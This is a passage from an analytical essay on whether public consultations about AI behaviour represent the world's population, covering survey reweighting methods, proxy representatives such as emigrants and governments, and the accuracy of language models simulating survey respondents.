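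Driverless cars are an example of agreement across countries. In 2021, only 27% of people worldwide said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, and the share did not exceed 45% in any country. A consultation held almost anywhere would have found that the public was not ready for such cars.

Some principles for chatbots also attract wide support. PRISM's participants rated the importance of accurate, fluent and helpful answers between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. OpenAI would probably keep a rule that ChatGPT should be accurate, no matter who took part in its surveys. It is less certain that rules on how human a chatbot should sound would stay the same. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that, of the PRISM participants who raised this subject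 in their written instructions, 57% wanted a human-like model and 33% did not.

Agreement in one country may not extend to others. Americans broadly support government involvement in AI, but in Pew's survey the share of people who trust their own government to regulate it well ranges from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. People can also agree on a value but interpret it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study, Global AI Dialogues, in which participants in several countries wanted AI in education to be accessible. Nigerians took this to mean good answers, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean answers tailored to the student.

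Participants also influence which topics come up. In PRISM, where people chose what to discuss, Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. With fewer Americans, a smaller share of the conversations would have been about abortion, even if everyone had rated the replies the same way.

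## Can statistical reweighting correct the gap?

An organiser with too few rural Africans in her sample can recruit more of them, or she can reweight the sample so that the ones she has count for more. Reweighting is much cheaper. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) cites a comparison in which an interview cost $10 online and $192 face to face. Pollsters have weighted their samples for decades, and Anthropic weighted its American survey to match the census.

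The simplest method is post-stratification. The analyst divides people into groups whose size in the population is known, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Take the imaginary world of three countries that illustrated the GRI, and suppose the question is whether chatbots should avoid jokes about religion.

| Country | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Say yes |
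|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 80% |

Without weights, 62% of the sample says yes. With weights, the figure is 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 50%, which is correct for this world if two conditions hold. First, every group must contain at least one respondent, because weighting cannot supply the answers of a group that has none. Second, within each group, the people who answered must resemble the people who did not. If every respondent from country A lives in its capital, a weight of 3 uses the capital's residents to represent the whole country.

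Reweighting needs groups whose members are alike and that each include some participants, but it is hard to meet both conditions at once. People in Nigeria, for example, differ too much to treat as one group, so the analyst splits them by age, then education, then whether they live in a town or the countryside. Each split makes the people within a group more similar but leaves more groups with no participants.

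### Coping with too many groups

Often the analyst does not know the size of each small group. A statistics office may publish how many people are women and how many live in the countryside, but not how many are rural women. A method called raking needs only the separate totals. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample has the right share of women, then adjusts them again for the right share of rural people, which makes the share of women slightly wrong again. She repeats the two steps until both shares are right.

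Raking can miss large gaps that don't show in the totals. The earlier example sampled only women from one country and only men from another of equal size. Its totals for gender and country are already correct, so raking would leave every weight at 1, even though half the population is missing. Arletti and colleagues add that raking can produce extreme weights. Analysts often cap these, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back part of the original imbalance.

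Another method is to estimate each person's chance of being in the sample and weight by its inverse, so that someone with half the usual chance counts double. The analyst needs a second, representative survey that recorded the same traits. Those running a consultation could in principle use one from Gallup or the World Values Survey to learn how their participants differ from other people in, say, education or internet access. The weights still would not make up for the absence of people who had no chance of taking part.

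To handle groups with few respondents, multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) starts with a model that predicts people's answers from their traits. If only three people in a group responded and all three said yes, the model pulls the group's estimate below 100%, towards the answers of similar groups with more respondents. The analyst then averages the estimates for all the groups, weighting each by its share of the population.

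MRP can estimate the views of a group with no respondents, such as rural Malawian women over 50, from the answers of urban Malawians and of older rural women elsewhere. The estimate may be a poor guess, since Wightman and colleagues found that in Europe neither a person's country nor their social position is a good substitute for the other.

### What weighting costs

Even when both conditions hold, weighting makes an estimate less precise, because the result leans on the few people with large weights. The design effect measures this loss. If p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population,

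design effect = q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + …

effective sample size = number of respondents ÷ design effect

For the three countries, the design effect is 0.36/0.2 + 0.09/0.5 + 0.01/0.3, or about 2. After weighting, 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 500. Almost all of the lost precision comes from country A, which contributes 1.8 to the design effect.

Having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. Suppose one sample of 1,000 is split 51/39/10 between the three countries and another 65/34/1. Both have a GRI of 0.91, but the first has an effective size of about 965 and the second about 550, because ten people from country C have to count as a hundred. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend publishing the effective sample size next to the GRI.

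They calculated it for the first seven rounds of Global Dialogues. The margins of error below follow from the usual formula, 98/√n.

| How the answers are weighted | Average design effect | Average effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not weighted | 1 | 1,075 | ±3 points |
| By country, gender and age | 3.04 | 189 | ±7 points |
| By country and urban or rural residence | 11.41 | 96 | ±10 points |

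Recruiting more participants did not reliably increase the effective sample size. After weighting by country, gender and age, the second round's 1,105 participants had an effective sample size of 136, while the fourth round's 1,050 had one of 233.

Correcting for rural residence reduces precision more because so few participants were rural. Rural India alone has about 12% of the world's people. If ten participants in a round of 1,075 came from there, each would have to count as nearly thirteen people, and this one group would add about 1.5 to the design effect. The weighted result for the world would then depend heavily on those ten participants' answers.

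The figure of 189 needs some explanation, since 1,075 divided by 3.04 is about 354. The difference is a coverage adjustment. Hadfield and Konya first drop every group in which nobody took part and rescale the remaining groups to add up to 100%. They then multiply the result by the share of participants who could be matched to a group in the population data:

effective sample size = number of respondents × share matched ÷ design effect

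The reported averages imply that a little over half of participants were matched for country by gender by age, and close to 100% for urban or rural residence. It is odd that nearly half would belong to no known combination of country, gender and age, and the paper gives no reason. There may be a mismatch in the data, in which case 189 is too low and the GRI for the same breakdown probably is too. Even 354 would mean that weighting reduced the effective sample size by two-thirds.

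Both numbers are too favorable in another respect, because they describe precision only for the groups that had participants. The formula leaves out groups with no participants, whose absence can make a survey badly wrong about the world.

The World Values Survey loses nearly as much to weighting as Global Dialogues does, with an average design effect of 2.71. But it starts with about 57,600 people per wave and ends with an effective sample of 5,695, thirty times that of Global Dialogues.

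### Reweighting the Claude interviews

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews are well suited to weighting because the company published counts by region and the sample is large enough to keep sampling error small even with a design effect of 2 or 3. The table weights each region to its share of the world's population in 2025, using United Nations estimates. Both the counts and the weighted results are approximate. The table omits Central Asia because its count rounds to zero.

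| Region | Weight | Adds to design effect | Interviews not positive about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.16 | 0.01 | 34.5% |
| Western Europe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 35.6% |
| Oceania | 0.2 | under 0.01 | 35.5% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 0.5 | 0.02 | 34.0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.8 | 0.07 | 26.3% |
| East Asia | 1.6 | 0.32 | 34.5% |
| Middle East | 2.0 | 0.10 | 29.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 2.3 | 0.19 | 28.3% |
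| North Africa | 2.7 | 0.09 | 30.6% |
| South Asia | 3.9 | 0.94 | 30.8% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.2 | 0.96 | 24.2% |

Reweighting has a design effect of about 2.7, so the effective sample is around 30,000 and the margin of error is still only about ±0.6 points. The share of interviews that were not positive about AI falls from 33% to just over 30%. An analyst could truthfully report the new figure as the view of a sample that "matches the world's population by region".

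Reweighting makes each interview from sub-Saharan Africa count as much as nearly 40 from North America. But everyone interviewed had a Claude account, so a software developer in Lagos stands in for farmers in the Nigerian countryside, most of whom have never been online. In East Asia, about six-sevenths of the population lives in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Apart from anyone in China who got round the restriction, users in places such as Japan and South Korea therefore stand in for China's 1.4 billion people.

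Weighting can increase bias when the respondents it counts more heavily are the least typical of their group. Suppose two regions have equal populations. In the rich region, 60% of people like AI, as do 60% of the AI users who respond. In the poor region, 40% of people like AI, but AI users are mostly enthusiasts, and 80% of those who respond like it. Across both regions, 50% of people like AI. If 90% of the sample comes from the rich region, the unweighted result is 62%. Weighting the regions equally raises it to 70%, so the error grows from 12 points to 20.

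Something similar may have happened in the table. If people worldwide were on average just 1.5 points less positive than the Claude users in their own region, the true share who are not positive would be about 32%, which is closer to the unweighted 33% than to the weighted 30%. The World Risk Poll found much larger gaps between online and offline people, so weighting by region probably made the estimate less accurate, though nobody has interviewed non-users in the same way to check.

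### How a tiny correlation ruins a large sample

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much a sample of this kind can be worth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in any sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people answered and what they think. The sampling rate f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 for a question that divides people evenly. If people answer truthfully, the formula holds however the sample was collected, because it only rearranges the definition of the error.

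A random draw keeps ρ close to zero. With 5.8 billion adults in the world, a typical value would be around 0.00001. Suppose that in Anthropic's interviews it was 0.001, and the question divides the world's adults evenly:

f = 80,508 ÷ 5,800,000,000 = 0.0000139

√((1 − f)/f) ≈ 268

error = 0.001 × 268 × 0.5 = 0.134, or about 13 points

A survey with no weights would report 63% instead of 50%, with an apparent margin of error of about a third of a point. The effective sample size in this sense, which counts bias as well as chance, is approximately

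f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²) ≈ 14

Asking fourteen adults chosen at random from the whole world would do as well on average. Meng warns that having more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

The value of 0.001 for ρ is an assumption, and it is larger than it looks. When so few people answer, ρ cannot exceed about 0.0037 on an evenly split question, even if everyone who answers is on the same side. A ρ of 0.001 means that about 18 in every million people with one opinion took part, against 10 in every million with the other. An imbalance of this size among users of an AI product is easy to believe on the question of whether AI is a good thing, but it would be surprising on whether a chatbot should cite its sources.

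Response rates also give a better sense of what a sample needs. On an evenly split question,

effective sample size ≈ 4 × (average response rate ÷ gap between the two response rates)²

Meng estimated how uneven participation affected polls of the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the final weeks had together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters, which at that sampling rate means they were about 10% less likely than others to take part and say so. That imbalance reduced the effective sample size from 2.3 million to 400. The same 10% imbalance would also reduce Anthropic's 80,508 interviews to an effective 400 and produce an error of 2.5 points, because the number of participants hardly matters once selection is uneven.

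Weights change two of the terms. They are meant to lower the correlation, and may do so, but they also enlarge the middle term, by a factor of roughly the square root of the design effect when the sampling rate is tiny. For the regional weights above, that factor is √2.7, or 1.64, so the correlation has to fall by more than about 39% for weighting to reduce the error. Regional weights can remove the part of the correlation that arises because Anthropic reached more people in some regions than in others, but not the part that arises because Claude users differ from other people within every region.

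An organiser cannot find out from her own data which part is larger. Everyone in the dataset answered, so she cannot compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) states the general rule that correcting such a sample requires outside information about the population. After an election, pollsters can compare their estimates with the result and learn how strongly answering was correlated with opinion. The organiser will never have a similar count of, for example, how many people in the world want chatbots to be blunt.

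### An election forecast and a vaccination count

The best-known success for reweighting began with a very unrepresentative sample. During the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, researchers ran polls on the Xbox games console, and 345,858 people took part. Men made up 93% of participants but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of participants but 19% of voters. Before reweighting, their answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win by a landslide.

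Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, corrected the answers with MRP. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and choice in the 2008 election into 176,256 groups, about half the number of respondents. Most groups therefore had few or no respondents, and the model estimated their answers from those of similar groups. The researchers took the size of each group from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the government's population survey does not ask about party.

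On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the result. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points. The researchers published after the election, when they knew the result, but they used only population data available beforehand.

Reweighting failed to correct two large surveys that asked Americans in spring 2021 whether they had been vaccinated against Covid-19. Facebook and the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per wave. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the weighted results with official records of doses. By May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17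 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

A third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, came much closer with only about 1,000 respondents. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends a device to people who are not online.

The Xbox forecast differed from the two big vaccine surveys in how much its weighting variables explained. Americans' party and 2008 vote predicted their 2012 vote very well. Among young men of the same party who had voted the same way in 2008, those with an Xbox were probably a fair guide to the rest. The Facebook survey's weights relied mainly on age and gender, which are much weaker predictors of whether someone will accept a vaccine. The Census Bureau also weighted by education and race and was still 14 points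 out, so something else must have made vaccinated people more likely to respond. One possibility is trust in official institutions, which could lead people both to accept a vaccine and to answer a government survey.

Surveys about AI mostly weight or match on weaker traits, such as gender and age. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from 12,933 Americans on Prolific. They call the sample nationally representative because it matched the population within half a percentage point on gender, ethnicity, education and age. A sample could match perfectly on all four and still consist entirely of people who do paid tasks online. These people may well find AI more familiar, or more threatening to their income, than others do.

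The Public Record has the same weakness because Anthropic did not weight it by AI use, which was closely related to the answers. Suppose YouGov's panel has ten percentage points too many people who use AI daily at work and ten too few who do not use AI at all. The non-users were 16 points more likely to worry about job loss, so the national figure would be 1.6 points too low. That error is nearly three times the published margin of ±0.6, which covers only sampling error. It would not change a broad finding such as "most Americans worry about job loss".

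For a consultation on AI, the nearest equivalent of a past vote would be a person's use of AI and attitude to new technology. An organiser could ask about both in a few seconds, but it is harder to find out how common each answer is in the population, since no census covers them. Face-to-face surveys could supply the totals, at least for countries where Gallup or Pew already works. Organisers could then weight by AI use as well as by age and country, which would improve on current practice for people who are online.

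### Opt-in panels in poorer countries

The Xbox and vaccine studies both concern the United States, where researchers have good population data and official counts to check their estimates against. Even there, the American Association for Public Opinion Research advised in 2013 that, with opt-in panels, "claims of representativeness should be avoided". Comparable tests from poorer countries are scarce. Researchers there can weight an online sample, but they can seldom check whether the result is right.

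In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, conducted through Dynata's online panels. They set quotas for age, gender and education in each country and also weighted the answers.

Weighting by education makes estimates much less precise if a panel has few members with little schooling. If people with little education are half of a country's adults but only 5% of a sample of 2,000, then 100 respondents each count as ten. The design effect is 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95, or about 5.3, and the effective sample is about 380. These shares are hypothetical, but an online panel in a country where half of adults left school early could easily have them.

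Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rose with education and income. A survey with too few less-educated people would therefore overstate support for regulation. Weighting should move the result in the right direction, but how far depends on whether the few less-educated people on the panel think like other less-educated people.

The World Risk Poll offers a rough check on this. Among people with primary education or less, those who were online were nine percentage points more likely than the group as a whole to expect AI to mostly help. An online survey weighted perfectly by education would still have overstated the group's optimism by that amount. Part of the gap reflects differences between countries, which an analyst could also weight for. But the gap is a direct sign that the second condition fails for the people weighting is most often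 supposed to represent.

### Votes can be weighted, but not missing ideas

Much of collective alignment depends on what participants write, and reweighting cannot add statements that nobody wrote. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, an analyst could reweight the votes to match the population by race or income, and the ranking of the statements might change. But the list would still lack any rule that only people turned away by the familiarity filter would have proposed.

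The same limit arises earlier in OpenAI's survey, when its researchers chose the prompts. Giving the Kenyan and Indian participants more weight might change which reply ranked first, but it would not add a new prompt or supply the reasons an absent Kenyan farmer would have given for her choice.

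## Can someone else speak for the missing?

If an organiser cannot reach a Kenyan farmer, her cousin in London, her farmers' association or an official in Nairobi might be able to speak for her. The organiser can also prompt a language model to answer as she would. These are forms of *proxy representation*, in which other people, organisations or AI models stand in for those the organiser did not consult.

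### What entitles a proxy to speak

Theorists who ask what entitles one person to speak for another usually start from Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views she distinguished. On the descriptive view, a representative stands for people because she resembles them. The formalistic view concerns the institutional rules by which she gets her position (authorisation) and by which the people she represents can make her answer for what she does (accountability). The other two views concern what a representative symbolises and whether she advances people's interests. An organiser who doesn't know what the missing people want can't judge whether a representative advances their interests, so the practical tests are resemblance, authorisation and accountability.

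Nobody elects the participants in a random-sample survey or can dismiss them, so their claim to speak for others rests only on resemblance, which random selection makes likely. Without random selection, a proxy whom the organiser picks needs either evidence that she resembles the missing people or some kind of mandate from them.

Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the term surrogate representation for politicians speaking for people outside their own districts. One of her examples in *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as speaking for gay people throughout the United States, most of whom could not vote for or against him. She argues that surrogate representation fails the usual tests of accountability but can be judged by standards for the system as a whole. When a legislature deliberates,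 someone should voice each important perspective, and when it settles a conflict of interests, each side should have votes roughly in proportion to its numbers. *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (Mansbridge, 2011) calls for studying unelected representatives as part of the same system.

Her distinction is useful for AI consultations. One well-informed Malawian living abroad may be enough to point out that no prompt deals with accusations of witchcraft, but it is much harder to justify counting her ranking of four chatbot replies as Malawi's vote.

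Accountability is the hardest standard for a proxy to meet. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses "procedural standing" to mean people's ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about an AI system, rather than merely supply it with data. OpenAI's participants had little of this, since the company did not check its final wording with them. People represented by proxy have even less, because they usually do not know that anyone has spoken for them.

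### Emigrants

OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries but came from more than 50, so for at least 31 countries, the only participants were people who had left. The longer of two unlabeled country lists in the survey's appendix seems to give countries of origin. It includes Bangladesh, China, Egypt, Indonesia and Iran, which together have about two billion people. None of these five is among the 18 countries of residence that OpenAI names. PRISM also had only emigrants from at least 37 of its participants' countries of birth.

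Emigrants have no mandate from the people who stayed, so how well they can speak for them depends on how similar their values are. *Do Emigrants Self-Select Along Cultural Traits?* (Docquier, Tansel and Turati, 2020) used Gallup's surveys in the Middle East and North Africa to compare people who intended to move to rich countries with those who did not. Those who hoped to leave were less religious, and the young among them held more egalitarian views about men and women, although the paper cautions against overestimating the effect on the population as a whole. Living abroad also changes people's values. *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Norris and Inglehart, 2012) found that the values of Muslim migrants fell roughly between those of their country of origin and those of their new country.

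Both effects bring emigrants' views closer to those of the society they moved to, which is usually one that AI companies already hear from. Recruiting online in English probably brings them closer still. An organiser could estimate how much emigrants differ from people in their home countries by asking them a few questions from Afrobarometer or the World Values Survey and comparing the answers.

Emigrants can speak more freely than residents. A Russian in Berlin can say how a chatbot should discuss the war without fearing prosecution at home. But many Russians in Berlin left because they opposed the government, so their answers are poor evidence of what its supporters want.

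### Neighbouring countries

Organisers often treat a region as one population, as Prolific did with its regional quotas. This works better than one might expect, at least in Europe. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, predicted each country's average answers to 42 questions from the averages of other countries in its region. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.056, or 0.052 when the prediction also used national income.

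Wang had good surveys of all 30 countries. Elsewhere, an organiser may have one well-surveyed country standing in for many others, and neighbours can differ a great deal. The World Values Survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports average answers of 3.44 in Kenya, 2.23 in Nigeria and 2.31 in Bangladesh. On this question, Bangladeshis would have been a better proxy for Nigerians than Kenyans were.

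### Organisations, experts and governments

An organisation may have a stronger claim than an emigrant to speak for others, because its members chose to join and can leave or vote out its leaders. It also hears their complaints. A farmers' union that runs an advice line could tell OpenAI what farmers ask chatbots and which answers have cost them money. The organiser of a consultation would struggle to learn this from a thousand rankings.

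However, organisations are unreliable guides to what the public wants. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared the positions of powerful American interest groups with public opinion on 1,779 policy questions. The correlation between the groups' combined position and the average citizen's preferences was 0.04, close to zero. It was 0.12 for groups with a mass membership and −0.10 for business groups. These figures compare the groups with the whole public, and a group's own members may agree with it more.

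But leaders can also disagree with their members. More than four in five American Catholics told the Pew Research Center that the Church should allow contraception. Anthropic has sought advice on Claude's constitution from Catholic clergy, who can explain Catholic teaching with authority. But clergy are accountable to their bishops, not to the laity, and a developer who assumed that Catholics share the clergy's view on contraception would be wrong about most American Catholics.

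Experts resemble the public even less. In two surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Developers consult experts because experts know things that most people don't, so it is unsurprising that the two groups want different things.

Elected governments have the strongest formal claim to speak for the missing, because voters choose them and can remove them. But V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimates that nearly three-quarters of the world's people live under autocracies. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese people have had no free election in which to accept or reject that requirement. Democratic governments have a mandate on taxes and hospitals, but hardly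 any voters have chosen a party for its views on chatbots. Governments are least able to represent people they treat as criminals. More than 60 countries outlaw gay sex, and their governments cannot credibly speak for gay teenagers who turn to a chatbot for help.

### How a simulated respondent works

Argyle and colleagues popularised the idea of replacing people with models in 2023, when they had GPT-3 answer as participants in an American election survey. Researchers call the method silicon sampling. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. Their prompt gave the model a persona ("You are a female. Your age falls into the 18-24 range"), named the persona's country, and asked a question from the World Values Survey with lettered answers. They treated the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the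 share of such people who would choose that answer.

To score the model, they compared these shares with the real ones using

accuracy = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence,

where the divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Nine open models, tested on 160 questions in 59 countries, had average accuracies between 0.54 and 0.74. Accuracy tended to be higher in countries with higher incomes, more internet users and better-rated governments. It was low in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

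The individual errors are more informative than the scores. About 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, compared with over 95% of Iraqis. The most accurate of the nine models estimated around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

### Averages

Jian and colleagues used models that are now at least a generation old. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including some of the strongest available in late 2026. They asked each model directly for the percentage of a population that would choose each answer, and expressed its accuracy as a number of people:

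worth = average variance of one random person's answer ÷ model's average squared error

A model worth 20 respondents is as accurate, on average over many questions, as a random sample of 20 people. The table gives results for four surveys. The last column shows the typical error of a random sample with as many people as the best model is worth, on a question that splits the population 60/40.

| Survey | Guessing equal shares | Best of five small open models | Best model (Claude Fable 5.2) | Typical error of a sample that size |
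|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 3 | 12 | 79 | 5.5 points |
| European Social Survey | 7 | 11 | 45 | 7 points |
| Latinobarómetro (Latin America) | 6 | 8 | 17 | 12 points |
| Afrobarometer (Africa) | 4 | 6 | 17 | 12 points |

The best model is therefore nearly three times as useful for Africa as the small models, but still only as useful as surveying 17 Africans. Even this may overstate its usefulness, because the survey results were public before its developers trained it. On the General Social Survey, a widely quoted American survey, it was as useful as 345 respondents, which suggests that it had memorised some of the answers.

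Some of the predictions behind these averages are also very bad. Across all seven surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. An organiser usually wants to know about one particular rule, and she can't tell from the prediction whether that rule is among the worst-predicted tenth.

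She can't find out by asking other models either. All sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, only two more than the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models from OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence that either is right.

The answers of real people in another country are a cheap alternative to simulation. Wang found that regional averages had less than a third of the error of a simulation (0.056 against 0.180) and were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. But Wang used two small models, and the result might be different now. Bang and colleagues found that another population's answer to the same question was worth about as much as the answers of 10 respondents, less than half as much as the best model's answer.

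In a test that closely resembles collective alignment, Bang and colleagues had twelve models predict which replies the annotators of Meta's Community Alignment dataset had preferred for 130 prompts. Each model's predictions were as useful as asking between 5 and 14 annotators, and the models' combined predictions were as useful as asking 16. The dataset covers five countries, none of them in Africa, so the models could well be worse at predicting African preferences.

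A model's answers also depend on the language of the prompt. When forced to choose, 90% of Jordanians put security ahead of freedom, while 70% of Americans put freedom first. When asked in English to answer as Jordanians, one large model gave freedom a probability of 100%, but when asked in Arabic, it gave security 79%. Jian and colleagues found that prompts in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish usually improved accuracy, though some models did worse. Further training on Arabic text also had uneven effects, from a 1.2% loss of accuracy for Jordan to a 3.4% gain for Morocco. These languages all have vast amounts of text online. The studies did not test Hausa or Chichewa, and there is little reason to expect the same gains where a model has far less text to learn from.

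### Spread within a group

A simulation can get a country's average answer right even if it gives everyone there the same answer. To measure how much variation a simulation preserves, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means they are all the same. The test covered six questions in twelve countries and used a description of about 60 words for each respondent, including their religion and general values.

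The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on other questions from the same survey, correctly predicted respondents' answers 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common answer to each question. Its predictions preserved between 70% and 87% of the spread in respondents' answers in Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. On whether a man may beat his wife, it predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 people across the countries where the question was asked.

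A model that gives its single best guess for each person will always lose some spread, since two people with the same description may disagree. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with these descriptions would have kept about 31% of the spread. The Western figures are well above that, but the three African ones are below it, so the model also discarded differences that the descriptions could have predicted. Making its answers more random hardly helped. Asking for percentages, as Bang and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem. When Ziaei tried this with the older model GPT-4o on the question about wife-beating, the spread returned but accuracy fell by 12 points.

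Understating disagreement is especially harmful to methods that protect minorities. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, a statement needed support from each group of people who voted alike. A simulated Nigerian public with a ninth of the real spread of opinion might not divide into groups at all, so a rule that a large minority of Nigerians rejected could appear to have everyone's consent.

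### Subgroups and individuals

Proxies would be most useful for particular groups within a country, such as rural Malawian women over 50. Wang tested how much a detailed description helps by giving two models up to 20 facts about each of 685 people per country. With only gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (−0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding more facts did not consistently improve it.

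Within a country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the individuals described. The typical correlation was below 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model using five demographic traits. When Wang repeated one of the simulations, nearly all the variation between simulated people in the same country was random. A prompt describing a 60-year-old woman in rural Malawi may therefore produce little more than a guess about Malawi with some random variation added.

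Larger models do better, at least for Americans. Bang and colleagues asked models to estimate the views of 20 subgroups, defined by traits such as age, party and ideology. The best model was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the subgroup, while assuming that every subgroup agreed with the country as a whole was as accurate as a survey of 15. For broad groups such as men and women, however, that assumption was as accurate as a survey of 179 people and the best model only 34, so asking the model about women separately gave a much worse estimate than ignoring gender would have.

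### The case for simulation

Few defenders of simulation want to replace surveys entirely. One modest use is pre-testing questions. A model can point out ambiguous wording in a draft within minutes, and its errors do limited damage because nobody counts its answers. But it may miss things that confuse people, or be confused by things people understand. Wang's models ranked countries backwards on some questions, including one about gay rights, because the prompt gave a scale of numbers without saying which end meant "agree", while human respondents had a card with labels.

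The stronger proposal is to combine a model with a small number of real interviews. If n people answer and the model is worth r respondents, Bang and colleagues show that the best estimate treats its prediction as r extra people:

combined estimate = (n × people's average + r × model's prediction) ÷ (n + r)

Combining n interviews with a model worth r respondents gives an estimate as accurate, on average, as n + r interviews. Suppose an organiser interviews 50 Malawians in person and 60% want a blunter chatbot, while a model worth 17 respondents predicts 40%. The combined estimate is (50 × 60 + 17 × 40) ÷ 67, or about 55%. If each interview requires a day's travel, the model saves the organiser 17 days. With 1,000 interviews, the model would add less than 2% to the effective sample size.

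The organiser must know r, but she can estimate it only from questions that similar people have already answered. Small mistakes do little harm, because giving the model any weight up to twice the correct one still improves on the interviews alone. But if she used the best model's American figure of 79 where the model was really worth only 17 interviews, with about 140 interviews her squared error would be 48% higher than if she had ignored the model.

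Real answers are even more useful in the prompt. In weekly American polls, the best model was worth 31 respondents on its own and about 50 after Bang and colleagues added the results for half of the other questions. For subgroups, adding the whole country's answers to the same question increased the model's worth from 27 respondents to 163. Jian and colleagues got a similar benefit across 59 countries by adding a group's real answers to three related questions. For their most accurate model, the relative variation in accuracy between countries fell by nearly half.

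This is a promising way to use Afrobarometer or the World Values Survey, which have already interviewed many people whom AI companies cannot reach. But these surveys cover family, religion and government, and nobody has shown that the answers predict how people in Malawi want a chatbot to behave. Bang and colleagues advise researchers to keep full human samples for populations with little presence online and for single questions with high stakes, and rules for AI models can involve both.

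### The circularity objection

Developers consult the public partly because they suspect that their models do not suit everyone. If a model has learned from very little text by rural Malawians, its default behaviour may suit them badly. The same lack of text makes the model bad at predicting what they would say about that behaviour. A developer who uses it to simulate their approval and then trains on the result will reinforce what the model already does, and the next model will make the same mistake when simulating them.

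Good evidence supports the middle step of this argument. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes research that compared models with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. When a model has little information about a culture, it tends to fill the gap with patterns from its dominant training data, much as the simulated Iraqis resembled Americans. Using a model from another country may not help, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Nobody has yet tracked the full cycle through several generations of models, so we don't know how quickly the errors would build up.

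Participants in OpenAI's survey agreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. If simulated respondents had taken their place, their rankings and the Ranker's would probably have shared many errors. In tests by Bang and colleagues, errors from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. With simulated respondents, even 95% agreement would have been no evidence that people approved of the Spec.

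Defenders can reply that a model can describe a group's values without sharing them, just as an anthropologist can describe a religion she does not practise. The Jordanian example supports them. The model that chose freedom in English gave nearly the right answer in Arabic, so it must have contained the information. But Jian and colleagues knew which answer to believe only because interviewers had already asked Jordanians the same question.

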